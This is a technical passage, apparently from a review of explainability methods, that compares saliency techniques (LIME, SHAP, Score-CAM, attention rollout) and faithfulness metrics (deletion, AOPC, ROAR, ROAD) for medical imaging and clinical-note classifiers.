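The choice of features matters as much. In Ribeiro and colleagues' text version, switching off a word removes all its occurrences. The repeated diagnosis then becomes a single feature with a weight of 1, and the redundancy disappears unless the doctor writes "heart failure" in one place and "CHF" in another. For images, no set of superpixels can represent a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia photographs "retro", and a hospital's image processing could similarly change the look of a whole chest film.

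Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per explanation and set hidden superpixels to zero. A thousand copies may suffice for a film with a hundred superpixels, but a note with 1,485 separately scored tokens has more unknown weights than copies. The fit must then depend on the limit on the number of features, and another random sample may select different words. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

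### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists developed the Shapley value to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are the features. The Shapley value applies the averaging rule from the previous section: switch the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and take the mean effect of feature i on the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as a sum over the sets S of features that may already be present:

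φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the set S comes before i.

Two mentions can be added in only two orders. If either mention is enough, the one added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. Like the scores from integrated gradients, Shapley values always add up to the change in output from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations that are weighted sums, only Shapley values have this property, give zero to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

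| Method | Either mention is enough | The classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| RISE (irrelevant word) | 1 and 1 (0.75) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.25) |
| LIME, all copies equal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, very small σ | close to 0 and 0 | close to 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides the output sensibly, but it can give the same division for a classifier that needs two findings together and one that needs only either of them. Enlarged lymph nodes at the roots of both lungs are typical of the disease sarcoidosis, and a classifier may respond only when it finds them on both sides. Another classifier may flag an effusion if there is fluid on either side. For films with findings on both sides, the Shapley maps would mark left and right equally in each case, so they wouldn't show whether the classifier would still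 flag the film if one side were healthy. Hiding the left side, the right side, and then both would answer this with three extra model calls. The effusion classifier would return 1, 1 and 0, and the sarcoidosis classifier would return 0 each time.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which means 2^M versions of the input. Ten superpixels give 1,024 versions and 50 give about 10^15. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but replaces the distance-based weights with

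π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features kept and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. In LIME, by contrast, a copy that keeps only one feature counts for little because it is far from the original. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty input, which forces the scores to add up exactly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that fitting a regression in this way gave much more accurate values for non-linear models than averaging over a small sample of orders.

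"Missing" still has to be defined. Lundberg and Lee define the output with features missing as the model's average output given the features that are present. This is hard to compute, so programs usually treat the features as independent and fill the gaps from other examples. On a chest film, that may put part of another patient's right lung beside this patient's left lung. It also multiplies the computation, since filling each of 1,000 copies from 50 background films takes 50,000 model calls. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) needed about 45 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to explain a single note with LIME and KernelSHAP. They therefore tested these methods on only one trained copy of their model, compared with ten for the faster methods.

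The name SHAP covers several estimators, some of which use gradients. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the network's layers. Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were 50 random films, and they used 100 samples per explanation. With a single baseline, expected gradients is a sampled version of integrated gradients, which differed from the average over orders on min(x1, x2) in the previous section. "SHAP values" reported for a radiograph may therefore not be estimates of the quantity in the Shapley formula, and readers need to check which estimator and background images were used.

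### Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Class activation methods can also do without gradients if the user has access to the network's internal values. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, show an image in which the channel with the largest gradient weight, tested on its own, raised the class score least. Their method measures the effect of each channel directly:

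1. Run the image through the network and store the channels.
2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, run the network again, and subtract the class score of a baseline image.
4. Turn the resulting numbers into weights with a softmax, which makes them all positive and lets them sum to one.
5. Add up the weighted channels and keep the positive part.

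This takes one call per channel, or 1,024 for the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues. The softmax makes every weight positive, even for channels that lower the class score. If three channels change the score by 2, 1 and −1, their weights become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the channel that counted against the finding brightens the map slightly when it should darken it. Normalisation also affects how well the map separates classes. In one photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when Wang and colleagues used raw scores, but only the cat when they used scores after a softmax.

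Eigen-CAM needs only one call because it doesn't use the output. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) arranges the last layer's activations in a table of locations and channels, finds the first principal component (the mixture of channels that captures the most activity), and maps its strength at each location. The calculation doesn't involve a class, so a classifier with 14 findings gets the same map for all of them.

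Bany Muhammad and Yeasin added faint noise that made a network misclassify two photographs. The Grad-CAM maps changed with the prediction, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical. They count this as robustness, but it is a defect in an explanation, because a map that stays the same when the prediction changes can't show why it changed. Eigen-CAM still located objects better than Grad-CAM on all five networks they tried, with an error of 47.7% against 56.5% on one of them, so a method can improve localisation without reflecting the prediction it is supposed to explain.

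### Label-wise attention in medical coding

Many models that assign billing codes to notes already compute a weight for each position in the text, and researchers often display these weights as the explanation. They cost no extra calls. Mullenbach and colleagues built such a model, CAML, which gives each of 8,922 codes its own attention over the note. A convolution first turns every window of ten words into a vector h_n. For one code with a learned vector u, the weights and the class score are

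α_n = exp(u · h_n) / Σ_m exp(u · h_m)

z = b + β · Σ_n α_n h_n = b + Σ_n α_n × (β · h_n)

β is a second learned vector for the same code, and b is a constant. The rightmost form shows what the highlighting omits. A window contributes α_n × (β · h_n) to the score, but the display shows only α_n. Suppose "no evidence of pneumonia" gets a weight of 0.6 and β · h_n is −0.5 there, while "consolidation in the left lower lobe" gets 0.4 and β · h_n is 3. The contributions are −0.3 and 1.2. The more brightly highlighted passage counts against the code. The weights must also sum to one, so some passage gets the highest weight even when nothing in the note supports the code.

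In CAML, a highlight can be traced to ten known words. *PLM-ICD* (2022) replaces the convolution with a BERT-type model that encodes a long summary in segments, then applies label-wise attention to all the token vectors. Removing this attention lowered the micro-F score, which combines precision and recall over all codes, from 59.8 to 48.0. But the attention weights apply to hidden representations, after many layers of self-attention have mixed the tokens within each segment. Edin and colleagues point out that the vector at one position may represent any token, or several. They suspect that the encoder stores context in uninformative tokens such as punctuation, since training does not penalise this. The vector at a highlighted comma may therefore encode a diagnosis from the previous sentence, and the vector at a highlighted "pneumonia" may encode the "no" before it.

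### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace these mixed representations back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights W of each layer over its heads, mix in the identity matrix I, as the gradient version in the previous section does, and multiply the layers together:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

R = A_N × … × A_2 × A_1

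In a vision transformer, the map is the class token's row of R. Suppose that in layer 1 a patch of normal lung attends only to a neighbouring patch that contains a nodule, and in layer 2 the class token attends only to the normal patch. The last layer's attention puts all its weight on the normal patch, whereas rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token itself, so the nodule appears on the rollout map.

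Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the rankings with those from occlusion, which replaces one word at a time. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared both with input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The gain from rollout depended heavily on the model and task, and occlusion and gradients are imperfect standards for comparison.

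*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout, unlike the gradient version, gives one map for all classes. Both versions leave out the layers between the attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes its result as propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden states.

A patch token may also stop describing its own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that some tokens with unusually large values hold more information about the whole image than other patch tokens do. It hypothesises that large, well-trained models recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and use their tokens as storage. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), these tokens appear in areas with little information, such as uniform background,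 and make attention maps noisy. On a chest film, the black air beside the patient would be a likely place for them. A bright spot there could mean that the classifier uses something in the air, or that it has stored a summary of the lungs at that position.

The 2023 paper addresses this by adding spare tokens, called registers, that the model can use for storage. The 2025 paper adds them to an already trained model without retraining it. Grad-CAM has the same problem when it computes its scores from a transformer's late patch tokens. Occlusion avoids this problem because it hides the actual pixels.

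## How can faithfulness be measured when the model's true reasons are unknown?

Researchers can't look up which pixels a trained classifier used, so they have no ground truth for checking a saliency map. They can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data, but for an ordinary hospital classifier they have to test the map indirectly, usually with a perturbation test. This test hides or restores parts of the input in the order the map ranks them and records the output. If the brightest patch on a chest film drove the pneumonia score, hiding that patch should lower the score more than hiding a dark one. The test needs no radiologist, and it works for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

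### Removing the input piece by piece

Petsiuk and colleagues published two such tests, deletion and insertion, together with RISE. Deletion removes the most salient pixels first and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, which is small if the map is faithful because the probability falls early. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

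Researchers who work on text more often use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in output:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ_i [ f(x) − f(x without the first i features) ], for i = 1 to N

Here f is the model's output, N is the number of features, and "first" refers to the order of removal. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from removing the highest-ranked features first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC from removing the lowest-ranked features first, and lower is better because removing irrelevant words should change the output little.

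These four measures amount to two tests, because comprehensiveness matches deletion and sufficiency matches insertion. Since f(x) is the same at every step, comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the deletion area, which is the average output during deletion. Restoring the top three of ten words produces the same text as removing the bottom seven, so if sufficiency and insertion use the same replacement for missing parts, the insertion area equals f(x) minus sufficiency, apart from a small difference at the end points.

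Tests that remove pixels often use a different background from tests that restore them. Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant value but restored pixels onto a blurred image. On a plain background, the shape of the restored region can influence the prediction. The network may classify an image as a balloon because the region is oval, and a round patch of lung on a black background might likewise look like a mass.

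### Perfect explanations with different scores

Perfect explanations of different models can get different scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models that each add up four weighted yes/no features, such as whether a note contains each of four words. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Each feature contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are the correct attributions.

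| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Total drop after each removal, highest first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Total drop after each removal, lowest first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Model 2 does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature. A wrong explanation of Model 2 can match the perfect explanation of Model 1. For example, if a map ranks the fourth feature above the third and the first above the second, the drops are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and average 0.75.

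The way a model combines its features matters at least as much. Edin and colleagues built a model that adds 0.7 to its output if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Its AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order in which features are removed. If the model instead needs both features in each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so even the worst order scores higher than the best order for the first model. A billing-code model that reads notes with repeated diagnoses resembles the first model, so its comprehensiveness may be low however good the explanation is.

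Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score for each model and input:

Normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can reach. (The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lower one, as here.) Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 for their correct attributions, while the wrong ranking for Model 2 gets (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or about 0.73.

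Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, and 12 features can be ordered in 479 million ways. A beam search is faster because it builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders at each step. For N features, this takes about B × N² model calls per limit. With B = 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on an A100 processor. Because the number of calls grows with N², a discharge summary of 1,485 tokens would take well over an hour. Models that sort news articles by topic needed B = 1,000, possibly because several words had to be removed together before the output changed.

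The limits differ just as much in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed which of the twelve models looked most faithful, but it rarely changed the ranking of saliency methods within one model, and it can't change that ranking for a single input because all the methods share the same limits. A hospital can therefore use raw scores to choose between LIME and integrated gradients for its own classifier, but not to claim that one classifier has more faithful explanations than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that used raw scores to compare models. Their experiments use text, but the deletion area equals f(x) minus comprehensiveness, so comparing image classifiers by deletion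 area has the same weakness.

### Damage from the covering itself

A scan with black squares cut out of it looks unlike anything in the training data. If the network's output falls on such an off-distribution input, the squares may have removed the evidence it used, or the image may simply look too unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of unfamiliarity by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

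Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each saliency method, ROAR computes maps for all training and test images, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The larger the loss of accuracy, the better the method. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, by removing the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with ROAR it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

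In ROAR tests on photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad was worse than a single unaveraged map. Squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), worked much better. The experiment required 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each, and few medical research groups would have the computing resources for this.

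Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information about the label, whereas a clinician wants to know whether the original network used them. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token in the corner of the film. A faithful map marks the token, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network can learn to use the lungs instead and may be nearly as accurate, in which case the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant inputs can hide the loss of information. They suggest removing pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

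Remove-and-retrain can also err in the opposite direction, by scoring an uninformative map above a faithful one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs an example with two pixels, of which only the first determines the label. One map marks whichever pixel the model relies on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another always marks the first pixel and contains no information about the model. Removing the pixel marked by the second map always destroys the label information, so that map scores better.

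The holes left by removal can also reveal the correct label. If a network reports which lung has collapsed, a good map marks the left lung on some films and the right lung on others, so the blacked-out area shows which side it was. A retrained network can read the label from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested for this leak on small photographs by training a network on only the outlines of the removed regions. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one saliency method, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images.

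Rong and colleagues make the holes harder to detect by filling them in from the surroundings. Their test, remove and debias (ROAD), assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves all these equations together, then adds a little noise. The original network classifies the filled-in images without retraining, which takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

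ROAD's fill also made the results more consistent. A good method should do well whether the program removes the most important or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rankings of eight methods in these two orders had a correlation of −0.01, so the best-ranked method depended on the order. ROAD's fill raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without it, which still leaves considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues add that the two orders may measure partly different skills, since a method could be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

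ROAD probably works better for small findings than for large ones. If the map marks a small nodule, filling it in from neighbouring pixels produces something like healthy lung, as the test requires. But filling in half a lung this way leaves a smooth grey area without vessels or ribs, so the film is again unlike the training images.

ROAR and ROAD also give blurry maps better scores. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, choosing them without reference to a model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one rectangle. Compact holes destroy more information, so a map that marks compact areas has an advantage. To test this, Song and colleagues blurred existing saliency maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD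 result in 78 of 81. None of these images were medical, but the effect depends on the shape of the removed area, so it should apply to radiographs as well.

### Blocking patches inside a transformer

Attention masking hides a patch from a vision transformer without painting over it. It sets the patch's attention weights to zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so no other token can use information from the patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from the section on gradients, compares this with painting over patches in black, white, or the darkest value in the same scan. The black and white values were more extreme than any in the test scans.

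The study's classifier sorts scans of one breast into no lesion, benign and malignant. One transformer processes each slice and another combines the slices. The classifier's macro AUROC, the AUC averaged over the three classes, was 0.73. It was 0.81 for malignant lesions. The study tested seven saliency methods, removing 5% of the patches at a time. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for four of the methods, with lower values for a faster fall:

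| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black squares, Grad-CAM is hardly better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. A network that gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan would score about 0.33, so the black squares seem to have destroyed the network's confidence almost at once, wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the gap between random and Grad-CAM grows from 0.008 to 0.176. A researcher who tried only black squares could have concluded that none of these methods works.

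Painting with the darkest value in the scan gives a gap of 0.153, which is nearly as large. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from using extreme intensities, which are easy to avoid even in a convolutional network, where attention masking is not available.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but its results support a weaker claim. The replacement mainly changed how far Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored from chance. These two methods came first and second, or tied, with all four replacements, and the differences between them were well within the margins of error. Which of the two did better also depended on the measure, with Grad-CAM ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621) and Gradient Attention Rollout ahead on the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117).

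Attention masking avoids the false evidence that painted squares can add, but it doesn't fully solve the off-distribution problem. Unless developers hid patches during training, the network has never had to classify a scan from a tenth of its patches, so its output may be unreliable.

### One class or all classes

Deletion tracks the confidence in a single class, which puts class-agnostic maps at a disadvantage. Suppose a breast scan contains a cyst that raises the score for "benign" and a mass that raises the score for "malignant". A class-agnostic map, such as attention rollout, may mark both, while a Grad-CAM map for "malignant" marks only the mass. Removing the cyst may raise the probability of "malignant", because the competing class has lost its evidence. The attention map then gets a worse score, although the network uses both regions.

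For a comparison on equal terms, attention maps belong beside the class-averaged versions of the gradient methods mentioned earlier. These are the breast MRI study's deletion results with attention masking:

| Method | Map for one class | Map for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
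| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |

In a direct comparison, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and attention rollout scores 0.413, where lower is better. When neither map is class-specific, Grad-CAM does worse, scoring 0.475 against 0.413 for attention rollout. Grad-CAM thus depends even more on selecting a class than Gradient Attention Rollout does. However, averaging may be a poor way to make a Grad-CAM map class-agnostic, and the study doesn't claim it is the best way.

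A saliency map for one class may not show why the classifier chose that class over another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and point out that existing faithfulness tests mostly cover the first kind of question. A radiologist often needs the second kind, such as why the classifier chose "malignant" and not "benign". The whole mass may raise both scores, while only its irregular edge makes them differ. A map of the whole mass would pass a deletion test without showing what decided between the two diagnoses. Elisha and colleagues propose four new metrics that cover such contrasts as well as broader questions, such as "Why dog?".

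The breast MRI study describes its results as consistent with those of Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did best in both. But Barekatain and Glocker tested only those two methods. They ran them on four transformers, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images, and concluded that Grad-CAM consistently outperformed Gradient Attention Rollout on every transformer. Their own tables show a more mixed picture for deletion, where lower is better:

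| Transformer | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: Rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Grad-CAM does better on DeiT and DINO, and Gradient Attention Rollout does better on ViT and Swin. On insertion, Grad-CAM wins six of the eight comparisons and ties one. Its clearest results are on DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images. The breast MRI classifier also uses a transformer from the DINO family, so Grad-CAM's good result there may not hold for other transformers. Barekatain and Glocker also give no scores for a random order, which makes it hard to judge how good even the better method is.

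Outside medicine, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on a small vision transformer. Its deletion score was 0.492, against 0.480 for the random order and 0.221 for attention rollout (lower is better). This may be because the study computed Grad-CAM at the last layer, where the patch tokens' gradients can be zero, as described earlier. If so, the failure comes from the choice of layer rather than from Grad-CAM itself.

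*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on photographs of foot ulcers, using a network that outlines the wound instead of classifying the image. Grad-CAM matched the wounds better, but attention rollout scored higher on insertion minus deletion (−0.069 against −0.116). The difference was small, and both scores were below zero. Ranking parts of the image at random should give an average score of about zero if insertion and deletion use the same replacement for hidden parts, so perhaps neither method was faithful.

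### Putting the metrics to the test

Perturbation tests are partly circular. The beam search of Edin and colleagues finds the order of words with the highest comprehensiveness, and that order could itself serve as a saliency map. Edin and colleagues cite critics who argue that such a metric may measure how closely a method resembles the metric rather than how faithful the method is. Some other metrics have requirements that no explanation can meet. Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any group of features to add up to the change in output from removing that group. For the note that mentions heart failure twice, each mention's score would have to be 0, yet the two scores would have to add up to 1.

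If the metrics all measured faithfulness, they should at least agree with each other. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 saliency methods on 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, using data that included retinal scans, three-dimensional medical volumes and everyday photographs. For image classifiers, in 44% of settings on average, the faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would. They did so in every setting for expected gradients, the SHAP variant that averages over many baselines, and in none for occlusion, which one metric ranked second of 17 and another sixteenth.

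The ranks that three common metrics gave to six methods on images, from 1 (best) to 17, show a pattern:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Input times gradient | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Attention rollout | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 4 |

Class activation and attention methods, which produce coarse, smooth maps, took the top six places on ROAD, and methods that score single pixels took the bottom places. Song and colleagues found that ROAD rewards blur, which would explain this ranking, but the smooth maps could also be more faithful. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether integrated gradients or Grad-CAM appears better.

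Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how far they disagree. On that basis, they suggest expected gradients as a first choice and advise against class activation methods for volumes, where Grad-CAM ranked 12.8 out of 17 for faithfulness on average. They found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found one for VarGrad using ROAR. An average over many metrics is harder to game than a single metric, but it doesn't remove errors that most of the metrics share, such as those caused by off-distribution inputs.

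Some researchers blur an image and then restore the regions that the saliency map ranks highest. They plot the model's accuracy or confidence against the image's information content, estimated by its entropy (a measure of how varied the image is), instead of the number of pixels restored. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applied this test to brain tumour MRI and chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic. Score-CAM and a region-based method called XRAI did best, but in some confidence curves a random mask beat established methods. This may be because the saliency maps are poor or because the test is, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

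*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used two of these information curves and four other metrics to compare 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images, including CT slices, retinal images and tissue samples. The networks were the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. On average across all metrics and image types, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM was fourth on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-Base, and occlusion came first on CLIP. ViT-Base and CLIP have the same type of transformer, so training, as well as architecture, seems to affect the ranking. Klein and colleagues, in contrast, found that rankings usually carried over between architectures, with class activation methods as one of the exceptions.

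Kowsar and colleagues grouped their metrics into faithfulness, localisation and robustness, and found that the three groups rank methods differently. On ResNet-50, for example, occlusion scored 0.624 on the information curves but 0.248 on insertion. They classed the information curves as localisation metrics, although neither curve uses an expert's outline, so the gap is partly a difference between two perturbation tests.

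Their comparison of faithfulness with robustness depends on two formulas. For a map g and small random noise e, infidelity is the average of

[ e · g − ( f(x) − f(x − e) ) ]²

Infidelity compares the change in output that the map predicts, e · g, with the actual change. Sensitivity measures robustness as the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Kowsar and colleagues found that infidelity was almost the same for all methods while sensitivity varied widely, and concluded that the methods differ mainly in stability. However, they had rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the metrics. This removes the signs and units needed to predict a change in output, which may be why infidelity hardly varied. Low sensitivity isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a map that always highlights the centre of the image has zero sensitivity regardless of how the model makes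 its decision.

The benchmark also leaves out the cases that worry clinicians most. Kowsar and colleagues tested only correct predictions from classifiers with an AUC of at least 0.80. They excluded both chest X-ray collections because of class imbalance and unstable results. Many of the medical images were small ones enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels.

Researchers can also check a metric against medical knowledge. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) applied seven metrics to eight saliency methods on brain MRI from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. It compared the metric scores with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-by-voxel measurements of brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgements. Many widely used metrics barely correlated with any of the three. Scores also often depended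 more on the network's architecture than on explanation quality, which fits the limits that Edin and colleagues found in language models.

The metrics' dependence on architecture is a more serious problem than their lack of correlation with clinical evidence. The lack of correlation needn't count against a faithfulness metric, because the clinical comparison tests plausibility, and a faithful map of a network that relies on a scanner artefact should differ from the radiologists' judgement.

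Only one of the seven metrics did well throughout. It measures how similar the maps are when developers retrain the same network from a different random starting point. The study calls this robustness, though it differs from sensitivity to small changes in one image. The metric could help a hospital find maps that match known anatomy, but it is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Two networks trained from different starting points may rely on different parts of the brain, in which case faithful maps would differ too. A map that only traced the outline of the brain would be highly stable, even if it reflected nothing the network had learned.

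## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

One way to test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned is to replace the learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map barely changes, it depends little on the training.

### Erasing the training

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. One replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Its cascading form randomises the layers one by one, from the output layer back towards the pixels, and recomputes the map at each step until the whole network is random. The test can also randomise only one layer.

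The other test shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network until it classifies more than 95% of them correctly. The network can do this only by memorising the shuffled labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

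Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a convolutional network for everyday photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They measured the similarity of the maps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch. SSIM is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones.

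Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. For one photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible on these maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the image, or by its difference from a baseline, so even a random gradient produces a map that resembles the image. Showing only absolute values therefore hides the difference between a trained network and a random one.

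### Why edges survive

Some of the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights connecting it to nearby active ReLUs.

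A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Take a filter with the random weights −0.4 for the left neighbour, −0.2 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for the right neighbour, and suppose the brightness continues unchanged beyond both ends of the row:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
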